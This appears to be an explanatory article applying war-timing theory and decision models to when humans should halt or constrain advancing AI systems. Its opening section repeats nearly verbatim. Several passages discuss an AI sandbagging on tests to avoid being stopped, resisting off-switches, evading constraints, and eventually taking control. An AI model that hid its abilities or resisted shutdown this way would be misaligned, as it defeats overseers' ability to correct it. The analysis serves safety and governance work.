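# When humans should act against a rising AI capability: window theory and the timing of a halt

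## Van Evera's window theory and how it applies to humans and AI

Window theory, from the study of international relations, explains war through shifts in relative power. When one state grows faster than its rival, the leaders of the slower state have a reason to fight soon, while they can still win, instead of waiting for a war or a humiliating peace on worse terms. The MIT political scientist Stephen Van Evera gives the fullest statement of the theory in *Causes of War* (1999).

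Van Evera wrote about states, but people who worry about advanced AI describe a similar situation. AI systems gain abilities each year while human abilities stay roughly the same, so people might eventually be unable to stop a dangerous system. Anyone who takes that possibility seriously has to decide when to act. Stopping a system early means giving up whatever good it would have done, perhaps to avert a danger that never existed, but stopping it late may not work. Window theory helps explain why waiting can be a mistake, though Van Evera also thinks that leaders who acted on this reasoning had often imagined the window.

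### Two windows, and what they do to the declining side

A side is rising if its power is growing relative to its rival's, and declining if its relative power is shrinking. A side has a window of opportunity while it can still gain by acting but is losing the chance to do so. It has a window of vulnerability while it is becoming more exposed because its rival is gaining on it. Leaders can see both windows at once. *Preventive War*, a 2011 article by the political scientist Jack Levy, gives the German army in 1914 as an example. Its leaders expected to be able to beat Russia alone for years to come, but feared that by 1917 they might lose a war against Russia and France together. For humans facing AI, the window of opportunity would be the years in which a halt still works.

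Van Evera holds that war is more likely when the relative power of states fluctuates sharply, and he counts nine major wars since 1756 that arguably grew out of windows or false beliefs about them. *Military Power and the Causes of War*, the outline of his 2018 lecture, describes two ways that windows open. One state's army or economy may grow faster than the other's, or allies may change sides, which shifts the balance even if neither state's own strength has changed. Similarly, an AI system could gain power relative to humans without becoming more capable, if companies and governments came to depend on it and gave it access to money, networks or weapons.

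If leaders believe that they are in decline, that war is likely sooner or later, and that they would do worse in a later war, fighting now looks like the better option. Even those who do not want a war become more willing to risk one, so they bargain more harshly.

Promises from the rising side also lose their value, because there is little reason to settle a dispute today with someone who will be strong enough to break the settlement in five years. The problem is worse with AI than between states, because a developer may retrain a system or replace it with a successor, and nothing binds the later system to the earlier one's promises.

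Diplomacy also gets shorter, because leaders who want to settle disputes before their strength fades leave too little time to reach an agreement or to warn the other side how far they are willing to go. Van Evera gives Germany's misreading of Britain in 1914 as an example. People deciding whether to halt an AI system could make the same mistake. If they believe they have only months, they will act on limited test results and skip the slow work of persuading other countries to act with them.

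The rising side may change too. Van Evera takes from the political scientist Robert Gilpin the idea that rising states bring on conflict by demanding higher status and its trappings, such as a wider sphere of influence, which they think their new power entitles them to. It is unclear how this applies to AI, since status is a human concern and a machine may have nothing like it. The nearest equivalent would be an AI system, or the company behind it, pressing for more autonomy as the system becomes more useful.

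Concealment is the more worrying possibility. Van Evera discusses it in connection with the advantage of moving first. Leaders hide their grievances and capabilities because showing them would lose the benefit of surprise. *Military Policy and the Causes of War* (Van Evera and Mendeloff, 1998) calls this concealment the most serious danger of a first-move advantage, worse than preemptive attack. Shifts in power create a similar motive. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) points out that in the standard models of war, a rising state wants peace because peace lets it keep rising. It adds that Germany and Japan nevertheless went to war in the Second World War while weak and rising. A rising state that means to use its strength later therefore does best by causing no alarm now. An AI system with its own aims and some grasp of its situation would have the same reason to do badly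 on the tests that humans use to decide whether to stop it.

Van Evera writes that windows are "common in perception, rare in reality", and he quotes Bismarck's remark that preventive war usually amounts to committing suicide from fear of death. His book argues that windows are few and seldom large, that conquest is usually hard, and that other states contain or destroy most aggressors. Leaders start wars over windows anyway because they believe in windows that do not exist.

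Anyone who wants to halt AI because of window reasoning should take this seriously. But I would not apply all of it to AI, given the kind of evidence it is based on.

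## Van Evera's window theory and how it applies to humans and AI

Window theory, from the study of international relations, explains war through shifts in relative power. When one state grows faster than its rival, the slower state's leaders have a reason to fight soon, while they can still win, instead of waiting for a war or a humiliating peace on worse terms. The fullest statement of the theory is in *Causes of War* (1999), by the MIT political scientist Stephen Van Evera.

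Van Evera wrote about states, but people who worry about advanced AI describe a similar problem. AI systems gain abilities from one year to the next while human abilities stay roughly where they are, and at some point people who wanted to stop a dangerous system might no longer be able to. Anyone who takes that possibility seriously has to decide when to act. Stopping a system early means giving up whatever good it would have done, perhaps to avert a danger that never existed, but waiting too long may make it impossible to stop. Window theory helps explain why waiting can be a mistake, though Van Evera also thinks that leaders who acted on this reasoning had often imagined the window.

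### Two windows, and what they do to the declining side

The rising side is the one gaining relative power, and the declining side is the one losing it. A window of opportunity is a closing period in which a side can still gain by acting. A window of vulnerability is a period in which a side is becoming more exposed because its rival is gaining on it. The same leaders can see both at once. In his 2011 article *Preventive War*, the political scientist Jack Levy gives the example of the German army in 1914, whose leaders expected to be able to beat Russia alone for years to come but feared that by 1917 they might lose a war against Russia and France together. For humans facing AI, the window of opportunity would be the years in which a halt still works.

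Van Evera holds that war is more likely when the relative power of states fluctuates sharply, and he counts nine major wars since 1756 that arguably grew out of windows or false beliefs about them. *Military Power and the Causes of War*, the outline of a 2018 lecture by Van Evera, lists two ways windows open. One state's army or economy may grow faster than the other's, or allies may change sides, which shifts the balance even though no state's own strength has changed. Similarly, an AI system could gain power relative to humans without becoming more capable, if companies and governments came to depend on it and gave it access to money, networks or weapons.

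If leaders believe that they are in decline, that war is likely sooner or later, and that they would do worse in a later war, fighting now looks like the better option. Even leaders who do not want a war become more willing to risk one, so they bargain more harshly.

Promises from the rising side also become less credible, because it will later be strong enough to break them, so the other side has little reason to settle a dispute now. The problem is worse with AI than between states, because a developer may retrain a system or replace it, and nothing binds the later system to the earlier one's promises.

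A closing window also shortens diplomacy. Leaders who want to settle disputes before their strength fades leave too little time to reach an agreement or to warn the other side how far they are willing to go. Van Evera gives Germany's misreading of Britain in 1914 as an example. People deciding whether to halt an AI system could make the same mistake. If they believe they have only months, they may act on limited test results and skip the slow work of persuading other countries to act with them.

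The rising side may change too. Van Evera borrows the political scientist Robert Gilpin's idea that rising powers think their new strength entitles them to higher status and its trappings, such as a wider sphere of influence, and that their demands for these things lead to conflict. It is unclear how this applies to AI, because status is a human concern and a machine may have nothing like it. The nearest equivalent would be a company pressing for its system to have more autonomy as the system becomes more useful.

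Concealment is the more worrying possibility. Van Evera discusses it as an effect of first-move advantage, since leaders hide their grievances and capabilities to keep the benefit of surprise. Van Evera and Mendeloff (1998), in *Military Policy and the Causes of War*, call this concealment the most serious danger of a first-move advantage, worse than preemptive attack. The same motive applies to shifts in power. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, note that in the standard models of war a rising state wants peace because peace lets it keep rising. They add that Germany and Japan, though weak and rising, still went to war in the Second World War. A rising state that means to use its strength later therefore does best by causing no alarm now. An AI system with aims of its own, and some grasp of its situation, would have the same reason to do badly on the tests that humans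 use to decide whether to stop it.

Van Evera describes windows as "common in perception, rare in reality" and quotes Bismarck's remark that preventive war usually amounts to committing suicide from fear of death. In the book, he argues at length that windows are few and seldom large, that conquest is usually hard, and that other states contain or destroy most aggressors. Leaders start wars over windows anyway because they believe in windows that do not exist.

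Anyone who wants to halt AI because of window reasoning should take seriously Van Evera's conclusion that states often exaggerate their windows, but only part of it applies to AI. The conclusion rests on the history of states, whose armies and economies mostly change by modest amounts in a year. That history cannot show how often real windows open between people and something they build and deliberately enlarge. But people who fear losing their position tend to overrate the threat, and that probably holds for AI too.

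Van Evera might also allow for exceptions. He argues that windows are larger where conquest is easy, because a small edge then turns into large gains. His 1998 outline lists large windows, with a question mark, among the circumstances in which an offensive strategy might be best, but the 2018 version omits the item. For AI, the corresponding question is whether a modest lead in ability would let a system take and keep control of things that matter, which past wars do not settle.

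### "Better now than later"

Preventive action means acting now to keep a rival from becoming stronger later. Preemptive action is a response to an attack that leaders think is imminent. Levy sums up the preventive motive as "better now than later". He says preemptors do not want a war but feel they have no choice, while preventers want one soon because they expect a worse one later.

Van Evera distinguishes preemptive from preventive war by who gains from moving first. Both sides do before a preemptive war, but before a preventive war only the declining side wants to fight, and the rising side would rather be left alone. He cares about the distinction because the remedies differ. Better warning of an attack lowers the risk of preemptive war but does nothing about a coming shift in power. With AI, cutting off a system that engineers have caught copying itself to outside servers is preemptive,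 while refusing to train its successor because the successor might be able to do the same undetected is preventive. Better monitoring helps a great deal with the copying but only a little with the decision about the successor.

Decline alone does not make leaders fight. Britain let the United States overtake it, and American presidents let the Soviet Union and then China acquire nuclear weapons. According to Levy, the motive to fight is stronger when the shift in power is larger or looks permanent. Speed also matters, partly because leaders who cannot tell how far a rival will rise judge by its pace. Leaders consider the rival's intentions, whether they have other ways to protect themselves, their chances of winning a war now, and the losses it would bring. Before a limited strike, such as Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, they need to know how quickly the rival could rebuild,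 because a delay of only a few years may not be worth the risk.

Van Evera also describes two opposing pressures on politicians. A leader who acts now takes the political damage, while one who delays can leave it to a successor, which favours delay. But psychologists have found that people take bigger gambles when they face losses, as a leader in decline does. Either pressure could distort a decision about AI. A minister may put off closing a profitable industry for fear of losing votes, while one who is convinced that humanity is losing control may gamble on something drastic.

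Levy reserves the term "preventive war" for military responses to military threats, and he complains that broader definitions group too many things together. Applying the idea to AI requires a broader definition, because most of what humans could do to an AI system involves no force.

### Why the two sides may fail to strike a deal

Fear of decline explains why a side might want to fight, but not why the other side doesn't offer it enough to prevent a war. Because war is destructive, both sides would do better to agree in advance on the split that a war would be likely to produce, and to share what the fighting would have wasted. The political scientist James Fearon built a theory on this puzzle in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). He argued that earlier writing on preventive war had not asked what stops a rising state, which does not want to be attacked while it is weak, from offering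 enough concessions to make an attack pointless.

His answer is a commitment problem, in which both sides would prefer a deal to conflict, but the deal fails because one side cannot credibly promise to keep it after becoming stronger.

In an example of how this works, humans and an AI side divide something worth 1, such as control over resources, in each of two periods. The model makes the large assumption that the AI side has aims and can accept or refuse terms. If the two sides fight, the winner takes everything from then on, and each side loses 0.1 once. Humans would win with probability 0.9 in the first period and 0.3 in the second.

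If there were only one period, the two sides could easily avoid war. Humans would expect 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 from fighting and the AI side would expect 0.1 − 0.1 = 0, so any split that leaves humans with between 0.8 and 1 would give both sides more than war.

But by the second period, the AI side expects 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 from fighting. It will refuse anything less, so humans can keep at most 0.4. If humans fight in the first period, they expect 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.7 over the two periods. If they keep the peace, they can get at most 1 in the first period and 0.4 in the second, for a total of 1.4. Humans therefore do better by fighting at once, even though the AI side has offered them the whole of the first period.

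| Outcome over both periods | Humans | AI side | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| War in the first period | 1.7 | 0.1 | 1.8 |
| Peace; the AI side concedes everything at first, and humans later keep the most they can | 1.4 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| Peace; the AI side concedes everything at first, and later dictates the terms | 1.2 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| A binding promise of 0.875 to humans in each period | 1.75 | 0.25 | 2.0 |

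The row with 1.2 is closest to Fearon's set-up, in which the rising side makes the demands and leaves the declining side only what it could get by fighting, here 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. The last row is the deal that both sides would prefer to war. The AI side would gladly sign it at the start, but in the second period the deal would give it 0.125 while fighting would give it 0.6, and humans can foresee this.

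Nobody in the example is wrong about the odds or lying, and the AI side need not be planning an attack. Fearon stresses that the declining side fights because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, and that it may not fear invasion at all. Likewise, humans would have reason to worry about AI even without a machine uprising if they would one day have to live on terms they had no power to refuse.

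In the example, the humans would gain nothing by going to war if their chance of winning in the second period were still at least 0.6, or if the two sides' combined costs of fighting were at least 0.5 instead of 0.2. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) gives the general condition: bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more in one period than the amount that peace would save. Here, the payoff the AI side can secure by fighting rises from 0.1 to 0.6, a shift of 0.5, while peace saves only 0.2. Because the condition concerns the shift per period, slowing the rising side's growth can make a deal possible even if that side ends up just as strong.

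Powell adds a cause of war that doesn't require a shift in power. A state may prefer to fight if defending the status quo indefinitely would cost more than removing the threat once. Permanently supervising very capable AI systems could likewise cost more than removing the threat they pose.

### Goldstein's case that AI brings such a shift

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies this model to AI systems that could replace human labour across much of the economy. He assumes that these systems have goals that conflict with human goals, can reason strategically, and have roughly human-level power. The last assumption limits his argument to a middle range of power, because much weaker systems pose little danger and much stronger ones would not bargain with humans, just as people do not bargain with ants before stepping on an anthill.

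Within that range he expects humans to be the declining side, for three reasons. The first is scaling laws, which relate a language model's accuracy to the amount of data and computing power used to train it. These laws have held over many orders of magnitude, and companies have a financial reason to keep spending, so he expects systems to keep improving. The second is emergent abilities, which appeared suddenly in models trained with more computing power, on tests that smaller models had failed completely. Rational parties may be able to adjust their terms as power shifts gradually, but a sudden jump gives them no chance to. The third is that AI systems may come to do much of the work of improving AI systems, so that each improvement speeds up the next.

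The direction of the shift looks solid, but its size is much less certain. Scaling laws describe accuracy in prediction, which is very different from the probability of winning a conflict. Goldstein concedes elsewhere in the same paper that there is no obvious way to convert a test score into a chance of victory. Some of the jumps may also come from the tests, since a test that gives credit only for perfect answers will show a sudden leap even when the underlying skill grew smoothly. So a drop from 0.9 to 0.3 is an illustration, since no one has measured such a shift.

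The argument also depends heavily on the assumption that humans and AI have conflicting goals. Goldstein defends this assumption by arguing that developers do not write a system's goals directly. They train the system on rewards that only approximate what they want, and what it learns may not carry over to new situations. He adds that almost any goal is easier to pursue with more power and resources, which would set a system against the people who hold them. If he is wrong, much of the argument fails, because humans would lose little by being overtaken by an AI that shares their goals.

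Some bargains between humans and AI systems would shift the balance of power. Goldstein gives the off-switch as one example. Accepting an off-switch weakens an AI system and giving one up weakens humans, so there is little room for compromise. A right to self-improvement raises the same difficulty, because even a limited right would shift some power to the AI system.

He also thinks that humans and AI systems could easily disagree about who would win, because there are no earlier conflicts to learn from and the systems are hard to interpret and behave unpredictably in new settings. He expects humans to be overconfident, since many people will go on thinking of AI systems as tools and will not take seriously that they could lose to one. Van Evera expects nearly the reverse, that declining sides see windows where there are none. Both could be right about different people. Officials who see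 AI as a rival may exaggerate the threat, and officials who still see it as software may miss it, so it matters which group makes the decisions.

Goldstein's remedies include a cap on the growth of AI capabilities, which in the example would keep the humans' later odds from falling so far.

### Where the comparison with states breaks down

Humans decide how fast AI systems grow, whereas the Spartans could not decide how fast Athens grew. People choose whether to start the next training run, they own the chips and the data centres, and for now they can switch the systems off. In the two-period example, humans have no control over the fall from 0.9 to 0.3, but in reality it would result from a series of training runs that people could stop. This is the biggest difference between the two cases, and it is mostly good news. It also means that window theory fits the present rather badly, and would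 fit better only as human control weakened.

Humans can also act without using force. A company can pause a training run and restart it days later, whereas a war kills people and is hard to undo. In the model, smaller losses from acting make early action more attractive. But the main loss from stopping an AI system is the benefit people would have gotten from it, which the example leaves out by fixing the prize at 1 in each period. Suppose that letting the AI side grow would make the second period worth 2, and that stopping it would forfeit the increase. The AI side would then expect 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3 from a later fight, and humans could keep 0.7. Peace would give humans 1.7 in total, the same as fighting now. If growth would more than double the prize, waiting is better. That result assumes that the AI side would still prefer settling to fighting, and a system far stronger than humans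 might have no reason to settle.

Fearon models each state as a single actor. He mentions but sets aside the case in which leaders benefit from a war while others suffer the harm. Something similar is normal with AI, because a company that builds a powerful system collects the revenue while everyone shares the risk. Powell shows that factions inside a country can cause a war that a unified country would have avoided, because factions, like states, cannot make binding promises to each other.

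Rivalry between countries makes this worse. A forum essay, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, applies Fearon's two causes of war to states racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and concludes that war is a significant risk before one of them gets there. That conflict is between two groups of humans. If one halts its AI systems, it may decline relative to the other, and its leaders know that.

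"AI" is no more a single actor than humanity is. Different companies run different systems, with many copies of each. Goldstein replies that a conflict does not require an AI government, only enough joint action to be dangerous, and that one very capable agent or a swarm of identical copies would be enough. That may be right, but it is a claim about future systems. For now, halting "AI" means halting particular systems at particular companies, which again raises Levy's question about limited strikes: how long would it take someone else to rebuild them?

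### What humans could actually do

Because so many of the options involve no violence, asking when to act makes little sense without saying which action. A constraint limits a system while it goes on; a halt stops its training or use. Roughly from mild to severe, the options are:

1. Developers test a system before and during its use and report the results to outsiders. This limits nothing, but people notice danger sooner.
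2. They restrict what the system can reach, for example by blocking access to the internet, to money or to its own code.
3. They restrict who can use it, or keep it inside the company.
4. Regulators cap the computing power that may go into the next system, or limit how far AI systems may take part in building it.
5. A developer pauses training for a fixed period and resumes if the system passes agreed tests. This is the first real halt on the list.
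6. A developer shuts down a system already in use and locks away or deletes its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model.
7. Governments ban a whole class of systems, and close the data centres that run them.
8. A government sabotages or attacks data centres, possibly in another country.

The order is debatable in places. A short pause may cost a company less than a permanent cap on computing power, and closing data centres that hospitals and banks depend on could do more damage than a small act of sabotage. The last option, attacking another country's data centres, is different in kind. It is an ordinary preventive strike between states, and Van Evera's warning about imaginary windows fully applies to it.

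People can reverse the milder options if the danger turns out to be smaller than they feared, so these options need less evidence. But they also depend more on the system staying within human control, since a rule about internet access does little against a system that can get around it. Levy similarly observes that when power shifts quickly between states, the declining side has less time to arm, find allies or reach an accommodation, which makes a military response more likely. People who put off the milder steps while those steps still worked could end up having to choose between severe steps and doing nothing.

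## What fixes the best moment to act: a worked model

A small model can weigh the losses from halting an AI system too early against the losses from halting it too late. The model is this reference's own illustration, and its numbers are made up.

### One more month

Suppose that continued development gives people a benefit of b each month until they halt it. The danger date is the unknown point after which humans can no longer halt the system. If they have not acted by then, they permanently lose control, and K is their total loss from this. Halting before the danger date ends both the benefits and the risk.

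Continuing for one more month yields a benefit of b and an expected loss of K times the chance that the danger date falls in that month, given that it has not already come. Humans should continue while that chance is below b/K and act once it reaches b/K. If K equals 100 months of benefit, they should act when the monthly chance reaches 1%.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Gan (2026), discusses a proposal that the b/K rule can be used to judge. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would cap the existential risk that each leading AI company may create, for example at 1% a month. Under the rule, 1% is the right cap only if losing control would be as bad as losing 100 months of AI's benefits, or a little over eight years. Anyone who thinks it would be much worse than that should want a lower cap. In the same group's worked example, the chance of catastrophe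 is 75% over 18 months of full-speed development, which averages nearly 8% a month. At that rate, another month of development is worthwhile only if catastrophe would be less bad than losing 13 months of benefits.

### Why the chance has to rise

If the monthly chance never changes, humans have no reason to halt later rather than now. Suppose K is 100b. With a constant chance of 0.5%, each month brings a gain of b and an expected loss of 0.5b, so humans should never halt, even though the danger date will come eventually. With a constant chance of 2%, the expected loss is 2b a month, and they should halt at once. Someone who accepts the risk today but plans to halt in two years must therefore expect something to change by then.

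Now let the chance rise, so that it is 0.1% in month 1, 0.2% in month 2, and so on. It reaches 1% in month 10, which is the time to act.

| Halt at the end of month | Chance that the danger date has already come | Expected net gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.5% | 3.5b |
| 10 | 5.4% | 4.5b |
| 15 | 11.4% | 3.1b |
| 20 | 19.1% | −0.3b |

Even the best date carries a risk of about 5%. Humans accept it because the earlier months were worth more than they cost.

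Halting five months before the best date loses about 1b, and halting five months after it loses about 1.4b. This modest gap depends on the risk growing by the same amount each month. If the risk instead doubled every four months and still reached 1% in month 10, halting five months early would lose about 1.3b and halting five months late about 3.3b.

Looking only one month ahead is a shortcut that can give the wrong answer. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, a chapter of a mathematics text on optimal stopping, proves that over a limited number of steps the shortcut gives the best answer if the case for stopping, once it holds, continues to hold whatever happens next. A steadily rising risk meets that condition, but a risk that peaks and then falls does not, because it might be worth getting through a few bad months to reach the safer ones afterwards.

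The stakes can also rise while the chance of losing them stays the same. The same chapter describes a burglar who faces the same odds of capture on every job and loses all the loot if caught. With a 90% chance of getting away each time, the burglar should retire once the loot equals nine average hauls, because the expected loss from another job then equals the expected gain.

Jones (2023) derives a similar result for AI in *The A.I. Dilemma*. He supposes that AI raises economic growth to 10% a year and brings a constant yearly chance of human extinction. Running it longer is worthwhile while that chance, multiplied by the value of a year of life relative to yearly consumption, is no more than the growth rate. He values a year of life in the United States at about six times yearly consumption, and the multiple rises as people get richer. If the yearly risk is 1%, the expected loss starts at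 6% a year against a gain of 10%, so running AI remains worthwhile until the multiple reaches ten. On one common assumption about how much people value extra income, that takes the equivalent of 40 years, by which time consumption has multiplied by 55 and the total chance of extinction is one in three.

If the yearly risk is 2%, the cost starts at 12% and they should stop immediately. If the value of extra income falls faster as people get richer, they should stop after about four and a half years even at a 1% risk. Jones calls his risk figures "completely made up", and nobody has better ones. So the b/K rule can only show what people would have to believe to justify a given date.

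### Response lag and where to put a trigger

The response lag is the time from the first sign of danger to an effective halt, including noticing, deciding and carrying out the decision. If the lag is six months, humans must order a halt in month 4 for it to take effect in month 10. If they wait until month 10 to give the order, development runs until month 16, and the chance that the danger date comes before the halt rises from about 5% to about 13%.

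If K is 1,000b, the monthly chance has already reached b/K in month 1, so the order should have been given before the model starts. A late order is still worth giving, but one given in month 1 takes effect in month 7, after a cumulative risk of nearly 3%.

Nobody can observe the monthly chance directly, but people can test what systems can do. A trigger is a test result or event chosen in advance to set off a halt or constraint. Suppose danger begins at a known level of ability, ability doubles every D months, and the response lag is L months. Then the trigger must be set at 2^(−L/D) times the dangerous level, because ability reaches that point L months before it becomes dangerous.

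One measure of an AI model's ability is its time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The table uses a lag of six months and a hypothetical danger threshold at a time horizon of 160 hours, about a month of full-time work. Its three doubling times roughly span the published estimates.

| Doubling time | Trigger as a share of the dangerous level | Trigger if danger begins at 160 hours |
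|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 55% | 88 hours |
| 4 months | 35% | 57 hours |
| 89 days | 24% | 39 hours |

If regulators plan for the fastest growth and set the trigger at 24%, but growth is actually the slowest, the system takes more than 14 months to go from the trigger to the dangerous level, and the halt comes about eight months sooner than needed. If they plan for the slowest growth and it is actually the fastest, the system reaches the dangerous level two and a half months after the trigger, and the halt comes three and a half months too late. With K at 100b, the first mistake loses about 8b and the second about 100b. If those were the only two possible rates, planning for the fastest would be the better choice once its probability passed about 8%.

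An error about where danger begins matters just as much. If danger begins at half the level that regulators assumed, they lose one doubling time of warning.

Part of the lag can pass before the pause is triggered. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) calls for a significant buffer between the capabilities that a government AI project must report and those that would trigger a pause. Suppose noticing and deciding take four of the six months, and ability doubles every four months. A report at 35% of the dangerous level gives officials time to do both before ability reaches 71%. The pause can be triggered at that point because it needs only two months' notice.

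If responding to an AI advance takes longer than the gap before the next one, that does not prove people are in danger. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) compares the interval between important capability changes reaching users with the time needed to assess and respond to them. It notes that even when the response is slower, existing restrictions may already cover the new behaviour, or the company may hold the system back until further controls are ready. The trigger formula applies to abilities that existing safeguards would not contain.

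### False alarms and misses

A trigger can go off when there is no danger or fail to go off when there is. Let C be the loss caused by halting. If a halt would prevent a loss of K, it is worthwhile when the probability of danger is above C/K. A 12-month halt gives up about 12b in benefits, so the probability has to exceed 12% if K is 100b, but only 1.2% if K is 1,000b. A three-month halt gives up a quarter as much, so the threshold is a quarter as high. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) similarly argues that thresholds for AI misuse should start from expected harm, meaning the damage weighted by its probability.

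At these thresholds, most justified halts will be false alarms. Suppose that 2% of new systems are dangerous, and that a test flags 90% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the safe ones. Of 1,000 systems, the test flags 18 dangerous and 98 safe. A flagged system therefore has about a 16% chance of being dangerous. That is enough to justify the 12-month halt when K is 100b, though more than five in six such halts would turn out to be unnecessary. The calculation leaves out the possibility that people who have been through four or five unnecessary halts may refuse the next one.

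A pass is also weaker evidence of safety if the test is poor. With the test just described, a system that passes has about a 0.2% chance of being dangerous. If the test flags only half of the dangerous systems, perhaps because some of them underperform on purpose, that chance rises to 1.1%, which is almost enough to justify a 12-month halt with K at 1,000b.

States that watch a rival's weapons programme can make both errors. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models a state that sees a rival's nuclear programme imperfectly and, if the two have no deal, waits to attack until a weapon seems imminent. Sometimes the rival gets the weapon by surprise, and sometimes the watching state fights a preventive war by mistake. In the model, which of these happens depends largely on chance, because the watching state does not control when the programme advances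 or when it learns of the advance.

### When it pays to wait for information

The C/K rule compares halting now with never halting. Usually people can also wait, learn more and then decide. Economists treat being able to delay a step that is hard to undo as a valuable option, and acting gives up that option's value. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982) shows that, for this reason, a firm should not make an irreversible investment merely because the benefits exceed the costs.

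That seems to favour waiting before halting AI, since a halt is costly and the evidence is improving. But Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, points out that irreversibility can be a reason either to wait or to act now. A pollution policy has costs that society can't recover, which favours waiting, but pollution may do lasting damage, which favours acting now.

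In his example, a policy costing $2 billion would end emissions that do $20 of damage per ton each year. In ten years, people will learn whether the true figure is $10 or $30, each equally likely. By an ordinary cost-benefit comparison, acting now has a net benefit of $0.5 billion, but waiting ten years and acting only if the damage is high is worth $87 million more. If the pollution clears at 1% a year instead of 2%, acting now becomes better than waiting by $162 million.

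People can mostly reverse a halt to AI development but not a loss of control, so the case for waiting depends on whether the information will arrive in time to prevent that loss. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) describes the same trade-off in climate policy, where waiting can be best when people learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, but early action is best when they learn slowly and a tipping point could come fast.

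The flagged system from the earlier example has a 16% probability of being dangerous, and a 12-month halt would cost 12b. If a month's investigation would settle whether it is dangerous and K is 100b, waiting is better unless a dangerous system would have roughly a three-in-four chance of escaping human control during that month. If K is 1,000b, halting first is better once that chance reaches about 7%. These thresholds hold only if the investigation settles the question, and a month may be far too short for that.

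Some information comes only from building and using the technology. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) distinguish learning by doing, which risks irreversibly scaling up something dangerous, from learning by waiting, which delays the gains. Restraint now preserves the option to halt later. They find that when a regulator doesn't know what the company knows, the best guarantee against the worst case comes from a cap on how much the technology may grow in each period, adjusted as evidence arrives. It is also the only policy with that guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to abandon later. The proofs assume the regulator can enforce the cap, which is the hard part in practice.

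Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion about timing from the worked model. In their model, people do not know whether a new technology will ever cause a disaster, and each month without one lowers their estimate of the chance that it will. The best policy is therefore to adopt the technology slowly at first and speed up later. If the damage from a disaster would be large and would grow with the technology's productivity, faster productivity growth can be a reason to adopt it more slowly.

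The most important thing to settle in applying either model to AI is probably whether the chance rises or falls. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the danger is a fixed fact that time gradually reveals. That suits a finished product better than a series of increasingly capable systems. A year without incident is good evidence about today's models but much weaker evidence about their successors, especially if a dangerous system would have reason to hide that it is dangerous.

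### What the model leaves out

The worked model assumes a single decision-maker who gets all the benefit and bears all the loss. A company that gets 20% of the benefit and bears 1% of the loss would accept a monthly risk 20 times as high. In the worked example, it would halt in month 200, by which time the danger date would almost certainly have come.

A rival also changes the calculation for governments, because a country that halts while another continues gives up the benefits but still faces much of the danger. Suppose that a halt by the leader removes only a third of the risk. The chance must then be three times as high before halting is worthwhile, which puts the date at month 30, after a risk of more than a third has already been run. A short halt may avoid some of this. Gan reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped,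 and treats that year as a fixed limit on delay. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) adds rivals to the same framework.

The model also treats a halt as the end of all danger. Gan separates the danger of using a capable system, which builds up month by month, from the danger of training a stronger one, which comes with each advance. A pause in training stops only the second. But researchers can use a pause to make later systems safer, so a temporary halt may be worth more than the worked model allows. Gan also assumes that safety research becomes more productive as AI improves, an idea from a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

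Partial measures change the dates considerably. Suppose a constraint, such as cutting a system off from the internet, removes a tenth of the benefits and half of the risk. It is worth imposing once the monthly chance reaches a fifth of b/K, which is month 2 in the worked example. With the constraint in place, the full halt is not due until month 18. People get more out of the technology this way, but they run a total risk of about 8% instead of 5% because they continue for longer. This assumes the constraint still works on the more capable systems of month 17.

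Finally, a system may show less ability when it is being tested. Suppose ability doubles every four months, and regulators have set the trigger at about 35% of the dangerous level to allow for a six-month lag. If the system shows only half of its ability, its real ability is at about 71% when its test results reach the trigger, and the regulators have two months left instead of six. If ability doubles every seven months and the trigger is at 55%, a system that hides half of its ability has already passed the dangerous level when its test results reach the trigger.

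## The case for halting early, while humans still have the advantage

A trigger works only if tests reveal the danger in time, and people who want to halt AI development now do not expect them to. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, argue that building superintelligence with anything like present methods would lead to human extinction. Two months later, MIRI's Technical Governance Team published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a full draft text for governments to negotiate over. Under it, the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt to the development of more capable AI, possibly for decades, while people kept using existing systems.

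### Why stop now and not later

The argument starts from how hard it is to know what a smarter mind would want. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, reviews Yudkowsky and Soares's book sympathetically, though he co-founded the AI company Anthropic and is more optimistic than they are. The point he found most useful is that more intelligent beings tend to want a wider range of things, which less intelligent ones struggle to imagine. A monkey could not guess why a person prefers one lampshade to another. Humans would be in the same position with a superintelligence, and could not count on its preferences leaving room for them.

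Scher and colleagues argue that nobody knows how to carry on for two more years, collect the benefits and stop just before the danger date. Developers cannot reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit those abilities directly, and chose to limit computing power only because people can measure it in advance. They also expect the hardest safety problems to appear only in systems so capable that humans could not recover from a failure.

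Humans also have more control over AI now than they are likely to have later. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors in them, and one Dutch firm, ASML, makes the machines that print those processors. Governments that wanted to track the chips could start with these companies. Scher and colleagues think governments probably don't have large secret AI facilities yet, but may build them as they realise how much power AI could give them.

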